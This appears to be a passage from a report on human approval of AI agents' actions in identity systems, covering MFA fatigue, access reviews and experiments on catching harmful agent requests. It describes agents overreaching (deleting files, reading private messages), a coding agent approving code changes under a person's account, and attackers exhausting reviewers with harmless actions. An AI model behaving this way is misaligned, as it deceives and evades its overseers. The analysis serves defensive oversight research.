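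Several safeguards take the place of prior approval. Microsoft requires its detectors to have a precision of at least 99% for containment, so no more than about one detection in 100 should be a false alarm. Precision does not measure how many attacks the detectors miss. Microsoft first runs new detectors in an audit mode and then releases them gradually. Security staff can reverse every automatic action. For example, they can re-enable a disabled account from a central list after investigating, according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*.

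The earlier inequality shows why asking adds little here. Suppose a wrongly disabled employee loses an hour of work worth $60. If one alarm in 100 is false, even a perfect approver would save an average of only 60 cents per request. Sixteen seconds of an equally paid administrator's time costs 27 cents, so asking is worthwhile only if the delay does less than 33 cents of harm, and an intruder with a privileged account could do far more than that in a minute.

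The result changes if the account runs the payroll and disabling it would cost $100,000. A perfect approver would then save an average of $1,000 per request, which could justify a short wait if someone is always on duty to answer. Companies can exempt such accounts. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how to exclude specific users but advises against it, because an intruder who takes over an excluded account won't be contained automatically. An emergency account is still a reasonable exception if the company watches it closely. Companies have to open a support case to opt out of the automatic actions entirely.

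The time automation saves depends on whether an analyst is ready to approve the response. At the direct-selling company QNET, Defender cut a compromised device off from the network 128 seconds after the first alert, according to Microsoft. It spent 102 of those seconds analysing the attack before it chose a response. Approval by an analyst already watching the screen might have added 16 to 39 seconds, if Hossain and colleagues' times carry over. The delay would have been much longer if the analyst had been asleep or busy with another incident. Microsoft credits the speed with stopping the attack, but this is one case, chosen by the vendor, and it involved a device rather than an account.

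Attackers can also exploit automatic disabling. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes an attack in which the intruder triggers high-confidence detections so that the defensive system shuts people out. An intruder who made Ruth look compromised might remove the company's only available approver.

An AI help-desk agent could undo the protection by accident. Microsoft warns that automation which keeps all current employees' accounts enabled may reactivate an account that attack disruption has just disabled. The agent could do the same if an intruder posing as Marek wrote, "I'm locked out, please reactivate me", and the agent found Marek listed as a current employee. The agent should therefore have to check why an account is disabled, and the policy should deny reactivation while a security investigation is open.

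The same agent has a much weaker basis for disabling accounts on its own. If a ticket claims that someone has hacked Ruth's account, the agent has only the sender's word for it. But an ask rule that lets the request expire after two minutes would leave a real intruder signed in. A temporary restriction is a better first step. Defender, for example, can block a suspect account on protected devices without disabling it in the identity system. The company could let the agent impose a similar restriction for, say, 15 minutes while it contacts the security team, and require a person's approval for any renewal.

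## What have login prompts and access reviews shown about approval fatigue?

Identity teams encountered approval fatigue years before they had AI agents, in two routine procedures that require a person's approval. Employees confirm sign-ins on their phones, and managers periodically confirm that each employee still needs their access. Companies and researchers have counted the responses in both procedures.

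### Approving a sign-in that somebody else started

After an employee enters a password, many sign-in services send a notification to the employee's phone with a button marked "Approve". If a thief entered the password, the notification still goes to the employee, and one press lets the thief in. According to *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), people press the button by accident, to stop repeated notifications, or because they assume that one of the requests is their own.

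Employees who answer sign-in prompts every day can easily mistake a prompt they didn't start for a retry after a failed sign-in. *DuoLungo* (Prapty and Tsudik, 2026) studied 2,559 users of the Duo sign-in service at a Californian university. They took nearly 8 seconds on average to answer a notification, and 43.86% of survey respondents reported at least one failed sign-in.

Microsoft's studies found that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try, according to *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022). Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* reports that users accepted 5% of 15,000 fraudulent attempts that Duo catalogued between June 2023 and May 2024. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Microsoft's covers only the first request.

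Even a 1% success rate is a lot when attackers can try many people. IT Brew's *Push notification attacks are up but so is MFA adoption* (2024) reports that Microsoft saw about 6,000 push notification attacks a day between June 2022 and July 2023. If 1% had succeeded, intruders would have got into about 60 accounts a day.

In Cisco's data, most users who accepted a fraudulent request had received between one and five, and very few had received 20 or more. The second figure doesn't show that sending many requests is ineffective, since attackers may rarely send that many. But a limit of five requests per person would not have prevented most of these approvals, and fatigue in the narrow sense of giving in after too many requests explains only some of them.

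Refusal rates of 95% or 99% also make people look more vigilant than they are. In Cisco's data, requests failed most often because they expired after 60 seconds without a response. Some of those users may have recognised an attack and others may never have looked at their phones, but the service refuses the sign-in either way. This accidental protection is weaker when an administrator is expected to answer every request from an agent.

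Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, and researchers measured it in security warnings before anyone applied the idea to agents. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance and colleagues (2018) used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and partly recovered overnight. In a separate three-week experiment, people installing apps on their own phones heeded permission warnings less often over time, but the decline was slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

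### Number matching

With number matching, employees can't approve a sign-in just by tapping a button. The sign-in screen shows a number, two digits in Microsoft's version, which they have to type into the app on their phone. Employees who didn't start the sign-in can't see that screen, so they can't approve it by reflex. Sending more prompts doesn't help an attacker because, as CISA points out, each request has its own number.

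Weinert reports that number matching, combined with details of the application and the sign-in location, "eliminated" these attacks in studies at Microsoft's customers. He doesn't say how many customers took part or how long the studies ran, and he doesn't separate the effect of number matching from that of the added details. A large drop is credible, because number matching directly blocks accidental approval. Microsoft planned to enforce number matching for its Authenticator app from May 2023, according to SC Media's *Microsoft enables number matching for all Authenticator push notifications*.

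In a public comment, Carpenter quotes a draft of NIST's sign-in guidelines. Under that draft, a notification that simply asks for approval doesn't meet the requirements, even if it shows extra information about the sign-in, because the user could approve it without comparing the secrets (such as numbers) on the two devices.

An attacker can still try to persuade someone to type the number, so CISA recommends number matching only until an organisation can adopt phishing-resistant sign-in. Passkeys and security keys work only with the legitimate website or application, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Where Organizations Fall Short with MFA* explains. Even if a fake page fools an employee, it can't collect a credential that works on the real one. And an attacker who has only the password can't send an approval request to the employee's phone.

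Number matching is less useful for an agent's actions, because the approver often didn't start them. It proves that the approver is present, but most agent requests also require the approver to understand what they are approving. Like the short CIBA code described earlier, a number from Marek's screen wouldn't help Ruth decide whether Priya should become a Password Administrator. If Marek were approving his own agent's request, the number would at least stop a stray click, but he could still copy two digits without reading which group the agent was about to change.

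The sign-in question is also unusually easy, because an employee only has to know whether they are signing in at that moment. Some still get it wrong. Ruth has to judge whether a colleague needs a powerful role, so the low error rates for sign-in prompts are no reason to expect hers to be as low. Experiments with agents' requests give more direct evidence.

Phishing-resistant sign-in removes the decision altogether, as the earlier deny rules for approvers' accounts do for an agent's most dangerous actions.

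Refusals can also alert security teams to a problem. CISA advises teams to investigate denied login notifications, because the service sends one only after somebody has entered the right password. If Marek refuses a role grant he never requested, the security team should likewise find out why the agent proposed it.

### What happens in an access review

Access reviews cover permissions that people already have. The identity team lists who holds which permissions and divides the list among reviewers, usually the employees' managers or the people responsible for each application. Each reviewer decides line by line whether the person should keep the permission, and the organisation stores the answers for its auditors. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) lists several sets of rules that require such checks, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company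 accounts and HIPAA, the US law on health information.

In Okta's product, the main list shows the user, their email address and the resource, with buttons to approve, revoke or reassign the decision. Okta's *Access Certification Helping Reviewers Decide whether to Approve or Revoke Access* calls this a "to do" list and says that a side panel gives more information. According to the US Department of Justice's *Making Access Decisions*, approving access in its system changes nothing, while revoking removes the access either immediately or after someone signs off the whole campaign.

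A reviewer who approves everything finishes quickly and causes no visible trouble. Microsoft says access reviews are often a "checkbox exercise" that leads to rubber-stamping, though it was promoting a product to fix the problem.

### What low revocation rates show

The best figures come from *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management* (Groll, 2025), which analysed a quarterly access review at a European company with more than 15,000 employees. The company asked 855 reviewers for 71,464 decisions, an average of 84 each. They approved 93.9% of the permissions, revoked 1.2% and left 4.8% unanswered.

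Baumer and colleagues contrast that 1.2% with estimates from ten identity specialists they interviewed. On average, the specialists thought 22.8% of permissions in medium and large organisations were excessive. At that rate, about 16,300 of this company's permissions would have been excessive, and the reviewers would have caught little more than 5% of them even if all 887 revocations were correct.

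But the specialists were estimating for organisations in general, and this company reviewed its permissions every quarter. If only 2% were excessive by then, the 887 revocations could mean that reviewers caught 62% of them. Groll also expected most of the company's permissions to be correct. A low revocation rate is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure how many bad permissions the reviewers missed.

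Groll then used software that learned from each reviewer's decisions and predicted how the other reviewers would have answered. For one application with 36,181 decisions, it flagged 33 approvals as suspicious, and specialists confirmed that 30 were wrong. The researchers had set a strict threshold to keep the list short, so there may have been many more errors.

In one case, a manager marked for removal most of the permissions of two employees who had left the company, but a system administrator who didn't know they had left approved four others. The administrator needed the employees' leaving dates, and concentrating harder wouldn't have helped. Other reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too quickly.

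Incentives also favour approval. Baumer and colleagues point out that a manager who wrongly removes someone's access soon hears about it and takes the blame alone. A wrong approval may go unnoticed, and everyone who approved the same permission in earlier reviews shares the responsibility. Someone deciding whether to approve an agent's action faces a similar imbalance when a colleague is waiting for access.

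Baumer and colleagues removed most of these pressures in an experiment with 102 students. Each student reviewed 160 permissions in a fictitious marketing department, half of them excessive. A one-page document gave them enough information to decide every case. Some students saw "accept" preselected on every line, some saw "reject", and the rest saw no preselection.

Students with no preselection still kept 57.8% of the permissions, when they should have kept 50%. Their average results imply that they caught about three-quarters of the excessive permissions and wrongly removed about a tenth of the justified ones. Managers who had less information and risked disappointing real colleagues would probably catch fewer.

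Preselecting "reject" lowered the share of permissions students kept to 51.8%, but didn't significantly improve their accuracy in choosing which ones to keep. One student in the "accept" group kept every permission and one in the "reject" group removed every permission, so the preselection effectively decided both reviews.

### Better information, fewer questions and removal by default

Knowing when someone last used a permission gives a reviewer at least one relevant fact. Microsoft's *Perform access review* describes recommendations based on a user's last sign-in, and Okta has let organisations add their own information to reviews since July 2024. Neither company gives figures on whether this information improves reviewers' decisions. Last use is also easy to misread. An emergency account may be essential even if nobody has used it for a year. Recent use can also be a reason to look more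 closely, as when an employee who moved from payroll to sales still opens salary files every week.

Baumer and colleagues suggest limiting some reviews to permissions that have changed or that nobody has reviewed before. This would remove many repeat questions, but a change in the person's job would also have to trigger a review. Otherwise the review would miss the former payroll employee, whose permission stayed the same. Any mistake in the first review would also persist until something changed.

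Reviewers could also make one decision for a group of related permissions. If an employee has left, the manager can remove all their access at once. The same grouping would work for the earlier batch of 390 requests for 30 departing employees, provided that the approver first checks that all 30 are leaving.

Removing access when nobody answers is a stronger remedy, similar to letting a sign-in prompt expire. At Groll's company, it would have removed the 3,461 permissions that reviewers left undecided. Some of those reviewers were probably ill or had technical problems, so many employees could have lost access they needed. Removal by default suits ordinary groups whose members can quickly get back in. Okta's *Security access reviews*, for example, lets a reviewer restore revoked access while the review is still open. Unanswered questions about emergency accounts, or about accounts that programs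 use to run overnight jobs, should go to another reviewer instead of leading to removal.

Baumer and colleagues argue that when reviewers stop thinking and accept a preselected answer, the person who chose that answer shares responsibility for the result. An organisation that removes access when reviewers don't respond should therefore name someone accountable for that rule and the disruption it causes.

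### When an agent answers the review

Okta's managed MCP server lets AI agents run access review campaigns and manage individual reviews, including those assigned to the person using the agent. A separate tool lets the agent work through security access reviews. A manager with 84 decisions to make could tell the agent, "Approve all my pending reviews," and finish the whole list in less time than it takes to make one decision carefully.

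Microsoft's *Access Review Agent* describes a more limited design, in which the agent used a fixed scoring method to recommend approval or denial and a language model then explained the recommendation. The score was based on whether the user had signed in, whether their employment had ended and how closely they were connected with others who had the same access. The reviewer discussed the case with the agent in Microsoft Teams and made the final decision. Microsoft set 27 March 2026 as the end of the preview, citing customer feedback, and decided not to release the agent generally.

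Some of these signals would have prevented errors that Groll found, since checking employment status catches people who have left. But the agent also used decisions from earlier reviews. If a manager had approved the same permission without reading it for three quarters in a row, those approvals could make a fourth approval seem justified.

An auditor normally reads a completed review as evidence that a named, responsible person judged the access to be necessary. If software supplies the answers, the review shows only that the access passed the software's checks. Those checks can be worth more than a hurried manager's approval, but the record should make clear whether a person or software supplied the answers.

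*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) shows how easily that distinction disappears. Manji is the technical lead of a financial software start-up that was preparing for a security audit. The company required someone other than the author to approve each change to its main code. Over two weeks in October 2026, it merged 263 changes under this rule, not counting those made by an automated updating tool. For 71 of them, the only approval came from a coding agent using Manji's account.

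When agents submitted approvals through Manji's account, the platform recorded them as ordinary approvals by him. In some cases the agent had passed on his decision, and in others he had left the decision to the agent, but he kept no record of which was which. Manji recommends recording who had the authority to decide separately from which account submitted the answer. This is one small company's experience with code, but an access review has the same weakness when an agent answers through a manager's account.

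On an identity system, the agent may also be reviewing its own work. Suppose the help-desk agent adds an employee to "Finance-Read" in March and, in June, completes an access review on the finance manager's behalf. A mistaken belief about the employee's job could lead the agent to grant the access and later approve it, and the log would appear to show that a manager had checked the agent's decision.

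The agent can safely gather users' leaving dates, when each grant was last used and why it was made, and it can propose removals for the manager to confirm. The policy should stop it from submitting approvals in the manager's name, and an administrator can enforce this by withholding the Okta scopes that the review tools need. If a company is willing to let software certify low-risk access, it can use a published rule and log each result under the software's own identity.

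## Do people catch an AI agent's harmful actions when they are asked?

Two experiments from August 2026 measured how often people refuse an AI agent's harmful requests. In one, professional testers caught about one dangerous command in seven. In the other, people with no software background blocked about three in five of the actions an assistant took on its own initiative. Neither experiment involved an identity system, so an identity team needs to know why the results differ before it uses either figure.

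### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so an approval could do no damage. Anthropic also tested auto mode's permission classifier on the same commands.

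The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed only 6 that testers refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They caught 6, so the commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people too. The earlier formula for two reviewers assumed independent mistakes, so it would have overestimated the combined catch rate here.

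The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. This decline looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain why testers were already approving about five out of six dangerous commands early in the session.

The 5% figure is also close to the 3% of ordinary prompts that Claude Code's real users refuse, though the comparison is rough because these are different people. Asking helps only if approvers refuse wrong actions more often than right ones, and late in a session the testers may barely have done so. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so we can't check.

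Anthropic also doesn't say whether it chose at random when to show the dangerous prompt. If people who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the decline reflects who was still being tested at that point.

With 1,053 testers, the sampling error is only about two percentage points. The setting is a much bigger source of doubt, because the testers had no code, data or job at risk and could finish fastest by approving everything. A developer working on her own company's database has more reason to read each request before approving it. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was announcing that auto mode would become the default. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands. The testers were doing coding work, and nothing suggests they knew how to administer a directory.

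On his blog the next day, the software developer Simon Willison accepted that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour. He also pointed out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through.

### Why a 97% approval rate doesn't prove inattention

Outside the experiment, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic says a rate that high suggests many of them are clicking by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate alone can't show it, because the rate also depends on how many requests should be refused.

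In the earlier notation, where p is the share of wrong requests, h the catch rate and f the rate of mistaken refusals, the overall refusal rate is

p·h + (1 − p)·f.

An approval rate alone doesn't show how well someone catches wrong requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 are wrong. A perfect approver would refuse those 30 and approve 97%. Someone who refused 30 at random would also approve 97%, but would stop only about one of the wrong ones. If only one request were wrong, a perfect approver would approve 99.9%. The low revocation rates in access reviews were ambiguous for the same reason.

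Anthropic contrasts the 3% refusal rate with the 39% of plans that users reject when Claude proposes how to do a task. This shows that users do say no to the agent, but they can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, while most single commands give them nothing to object to.

The approval rate has also risen since March, when Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported it as 93%. Users may have become less careful, but a better agent would also raise the rate, as could a change in which users still saw prompts and which commands triggered them.

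Surveys give more direct evidence of inattention. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Sixty-four percent often did so for at least one type. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

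Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference could be due to chance. Similarly, an administrator who checks the directory thoroughly after a change may have barely read the agent's request to make it.

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after adjusting for how long and how often people had used agents. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the results can't show that awareness causes carelessness, but they suggest that briefing approvers on past incidents won't be enough to make them read what they approve.

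### Seven actions nobody asked for

Yan studied 113 US adults who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing trip plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 were overreach, including buying a lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet and reading private messages. The script had the assistant go beyond its instructions without any attacker involved.

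The participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- 34 people allowed or denied every action.
- 44 people had a model screen the actions first. It let eight run and sent the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the person.
- 35 people began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

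| | Approving every action | Model screening, then approval | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

People who were asked to approve each action refused about 60% of the overreaching ones but only 5.9% of the necessary ones, so their answers helped distinguish the two.

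People were no better at spotting overreach when the model screened actions first. The model sent every overreach action to a person, so people made all the decisions behind the 53.9%. They saw fewer prompts than the first group, and seven of the ten they saw were overreach, yet they blocked slightly less of it. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no evidence here that removing harmless prompts makes people more attentive in a session this short.

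People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who were asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model screening, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it is only suggestive.

Most of the overreach actions that ran did so because a person approved them, not because a rule allowed them. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Across the group, the assistant attempted 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules stopped 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules sent 199 back to the person, who approved 133. In total, 148 ran.

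The 39.6% includes everything that "never" rules blocked and is still far below 59.6%, so the group as a whole was more permissive. The strictest people chose "never", so more lenient people answered the remaining prompts. That could have raised the approval rate for those prompts, but it doesn't explain the gap between the two figures. Yan's data can't show why the group was more permissive. Perhaps people who had written rules assumed that the rules had already dealt with the risk.

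Recruitment might also explain the gap between writing rules and approving every action. Yan first assigned people to the three arrangements at random, but later recruited more people only for the group that wrote rules, and these later recruits might have differed from the rest. However, the gap was even larger in the original random sample, at 25.0 points, although only 16 people in that sample wrote rules.

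Fewer prompts did not reliably save time. Including set-up, the rules saved an adjusted 12.9 seconds, with an interval from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds lost. Over weeks of use, the same set-up would cover many more actions, so the saving could grow.

People also abandoned limits they had stated minutes earlier. Before the simulated day began, participants said whether an assistant should ever do certain kinds of overreach. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" later received a prompt for that kind, and they approved it in 24. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% of software practitioners said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data. Yan's result gives reason to doubt how firmly people keep to such limits when an agent makes a plausible request.

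Both actions in the category of access to private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them without blocking any useful work. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". When the assistant asked those 23 for permission to read their private messages, 17 agreed. Participants still reported feeling in control under all three arrangements.

An "ask" rule only postpones the decision to allow or forbid an action. An identity team that disagrees about whether an agent may grant administrator roles might choose one as a cautious compromise. Whoever answers the prompt then has to decide, possibly with less time and information than the team had.

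### Why the catch rates differ

Two other sources help separate the possible causes. Hossain and colleagues made half of the proposed actions malicious in their experiment that timed approvals. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports results from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. People had played the game more than 40,000 times.

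| Source | Share of harmful requests | What people were doing | What counted as harmful | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One planted request per session | A coding study | A clearly dangerous command | 13.6% |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 | Supervising an assistant | An action outside the task | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | 6 of 12 | Reviewing an agent's proposals | An action that broke the user's restrictions | 45.0% |
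| Wauters | About 34% | Playing a game about spotting threats | A command that threatened the computer or its secrets | About two-thirds |

**Rarity.** Players of the game missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer, while Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the commands that the company calls clearly dangerous. The two sets of commands may have differed, and people who choose to play a security game probably know more than average. Even so, many people can evidently recognise a destructive command when they are looking for one. The players knew to expect threats, which made up about a third of the commands, whereas the testers had seen only routine prompts and had no reason to expect anything else.

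Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions, "like supervising a new assistant", whereas Anthropic's testers had coding work to do, and each prompt interrupted it. Yan's participants had also answered eight questions beforehand about what an assistant should do. Five of those described it doing something the user hadn't requested, which was close to a rehearsal for the test. People can miss a great deal when they are concentrating on a task. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with compromised agents. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong after a general warning at the start, and 25.0% did with an alert that interrupted them.

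Session length doesn't fully explain why Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous actions than Yan's participants. Yan's participants faced at most 18 prompts, while some of Anthropic's testers had already answered 50 when the dangerous one appeared. But even early in their sessions, the testers caught only 17%, more than 40 points below the result for Yan's participants who had to approve each action.

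Yan described every action in plain language, such as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass", but a coding agent's command can be hard even for a programmer to read. Hossain and colleagues measured the effect of giving people better information. With a short description, volunteers caught 45.0% of the malicious actions. Exact parameters raised this to 56.7%, and the user's instructions with a log of earlier steps raised it to 67.5%. Organising the same facts around the action's consequence raised it to 75.8%, although that improvement could be chance. The extra information also led people to refuse more legitimate requests, from 8.3% with the shortest prompt to 14.2% with the most informative one.

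Clear prompts therefore help, but unclear prompts can't explain the whole gap. Even with the least informative prompt in that study, people caught harmful actions at more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

**The definition of harm.** Yan counted an approval as a failure whenever the action went beyond the task. One of the seven overreach actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and 30 of the 34 people who were asked to approve each action agreed to it. Some of them presumably noticed that they hadn't asked for the call but welcomed it. Without that action, the group's catch rate rises from 59.6% to about 68%. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment had no such benefit for the testers, so a stricter definition of harm in Yan's study would widen the gap between the two experiments.

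Personal stakes don't explain the gap either, because neither group could lose anything real. The most likely main causes are how rare harmful requests were and whether reviewing was the person's main task. No experiment has varied these two separately while holding everything else constant, so we don't know how much each contributes. Hossain and colleagues call for studies that vary how often violations occur.

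### Which conditions identity administration shares

No published trial appears to have tested whether identity administrators notice harmful requests among those an AI agent asks them to approve. The closest is *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025), in which Microsoft researchers recruited 162 people with identity management experience through a freelance marketplace. Participants worked on four tasks in a simulated small organisation, and about half could use suggestions from Microsoft's agent for sign-in policies. That group was 48% more accurate than the group without the agent, and needed 43% less time to reach the same accuracy.

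The trial measured the value of helpful suggestions. It included no harmful ones and did not measure whether people relied on the agent too much. In one task relevant to approval, participants received a complete list of recommended policies and had to say which ones the organisation lacked. Bono and colleagues scored the answers from 0 to 1, penalising both missed gaps and false alarms. People without the agent averaged 0.15, although most had more than three years' experience, and people with it averaged 0.46. Judging a single edit is easier than auditing a whole set of policies, but administrators who struggle to see which protections are missing may also struggle to notice when an agent removes one.

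A help-desk worker who approves password resets all day works in conditions closest to those in Anthropic's experiment. Nearly every request is legitimate, the prompts look alike, and other work is waiting. Until the organisation has its own measurements, it would be prudent to assume a catch rate nearer 13.6% than 59.6%, and a lower one late in a large batch.

Ruth, the senior administrator who approves temporary role grants, is better placed to catch a harmful request. She might receive one request a week, so she won't have answered 50 others first, and she can treat it as a separate task. Harmful requests would still be rare, and nobody would have primed her to look for them. Her catch rate could plausibly lie between the two results, but no study has measured anyone in her position.

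Harmful actions are also harder to recognise on an identity system than in Anthropic's test. A command that wipes a disk looks dangerous to anyone who can read it, but a harmful role grant can look exactly like a legitimate one. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) includes a case in which an agent prepares to invite Noah to a company's legal group as an administrator. In the task, Noah says that Iris, the data protection officer, approved this before going into a call. The request names a real group, a real person and a plausible reason, but its legitimacy depends on whether Iris actually agreed, which the tool call cannot show.

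The model under test, which sorts calls into run, ask and refuse, put an 89% probability on running the call in that case, when the correct outcome was to ask a person. A person who saw only the call could easily make the same mistake. Consistent with this, volunteers using Hossain and colleagues' best display approved 7 of 40 malicious actions whose problem was visible in the request itself, but 22 of 80 whose problem lay in earlier steps.

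The classifier's 89% catch rate was measured on clearly dangerous commands, so it may not hold for identity work either. In March, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, and Anthropic warned against using it to replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. In August, the company still advised users to review high-stakes production changes themselves. That advice is sound only if users review more carefully than the company's testers did.

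In a survey reported by Wu and colleagues, developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of the seven action types without close review more often than other developers did. They may use agents differently in other ways, but high stakes alone evidently don't guarantee attention. Administrators might still be more careful than paid testers because their names are in the log, though the survey gives little reason to expect it.

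The best policy can depend on which catch rate is assumed. Suppose one in 200 requests to reset a password is fraudulent, a fraudulent reset costs $10,000 on average, and letting the agent handle a legitimate one saves $30. Suppose also that the approver wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate requests and that each question costs 27 cents of the approver's time. Under the earlier formulas, allowing every reset loses about $20 per request, and denying every reset has a value of zero. Asking gains about $8 per request if the catch rate is 59.6%, but loses about $15 if it is 13.6%, in which case the agent should not reset passwords at all. Asking is better than denying if the catch rate is above about 44%.

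## What keeps approval useful when requests are many?

Asking for approval is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it costs. Suppose one in 1,000 of the help-desk agent's requests is wrong (p = 0.001), a wrong action that runs costs $10,000 (L), and each question costs $2 (c), or about two minutes of an administrator's time. Suppose also that the approver never refuses a good request (f = 0). Under the earlier formula, the expected harm prevented per request is p·h·L, or $10 times the catch rate (h).

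| Catch rate | Harm prevented per request | Result after the $2 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $9.00 | $7.00 gained |
| 17% | $1.70 | $0.30 lost |
| 5% | $0.50 | $1.50 lost |

The lower two catch rates are roughly those of Anthropic's paid testers early in a session and after 50 or more prompts. At either rate, the company would do better to let every action run without asking. Asking breaks even at a catch rate of 20%. If the approver also refuses 5% of good requests, and each refusal loses a $30 saving, the break-even rate rises to 35%.

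Hossain and colleagues measured a 45.0% catch rate with the shortest prompt. That rate would be enough, but half of the actions in their experiment were malicious, rather than one in 1,000.

### How many requests one approver can handle

The catch rate also depends on how many requests the approver gets. Suppose an approver with almost nothing to review catches 90% of wrong requests, and each additional request lowers the catch rate for the whole day by two percentage points. With n requests, asking saves n × (10 × (0.9 − 0.02n) − 2) dollars a day. The saving is $50 at 10 requests, about $61 at 17 or 18, $50 again at 25, and nothing at 35.

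At 25 requests, the company would save more without the last seven or eight, because they make the approver less careful with all the others. Each question still looks worthwhile on its own, since the approver catches 40% of the wrong requests, twice the break-even rate. A limit set at the point where individual questions stop being worthwhile is therefore too high.

The two-point decline is invented, and nobody has measured the real rate for identity administrators. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) used the same rate in a simulation with 125 hand-labelled coding-agent actions. The simulated reviewer was perfect for a fixed number of reviews, then lost two points with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64% of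 actions. Turan points out that this pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so the simulation shows the effect of fatigue without measuring how quickly people tire.

A very low limit may not be ideal either. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, a 2026 paper that also uses simulated reviewers, models their performance as improving during a warm-up period before it declines. No limit helps with an approver who catches only 17% at the start of the day, because asking that person isn't worthwhile even for the first request.

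Requests above the daily limit should go to another approver or wait until the next day. If they ran automatically, an attacker could use up the limit with harmless requests and then send the harmful one. Attackers can also exploit reviewers' fatigue. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. When the policy required approval for about 88% of routine actions, the tired reviewer approved the malicious one 40% of the time. When it required approval for about 26%, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions.

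Under the formula, approval also becomes more worthwhile if software first removes harmless requests. If one in 100 of the remaining requests is wrong, the break-even catch rate falls from 20% to 2%. When a mistake costs $1,000 instead of $10,000, the action might as well run without approval. At the original error rate, even a perfect approver would prevent only $1 of harm per question, and each question costs $2. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that approval of individual actions is already under strain, and mentions reviewing plans and flagging irreversible actions as other forms of oversight.

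### Letting a model screen the requests

In auto mode, Anthropic's permission classifier handles only some of the agent's calls. As Anthropic described it in March, the process works like this:

1. Tools that only read run at once, as do calls that match the user's own narrow allow rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because programmers can review and reverse them with version control.
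3. All other calls go to the classifier, including calls to outside tools such as Okta's MCP server.
4. A quick first pass decides whether to flag the call and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags the call, a second pass reasons through the case before deciding.
5. If the classifier blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach or asks the user.

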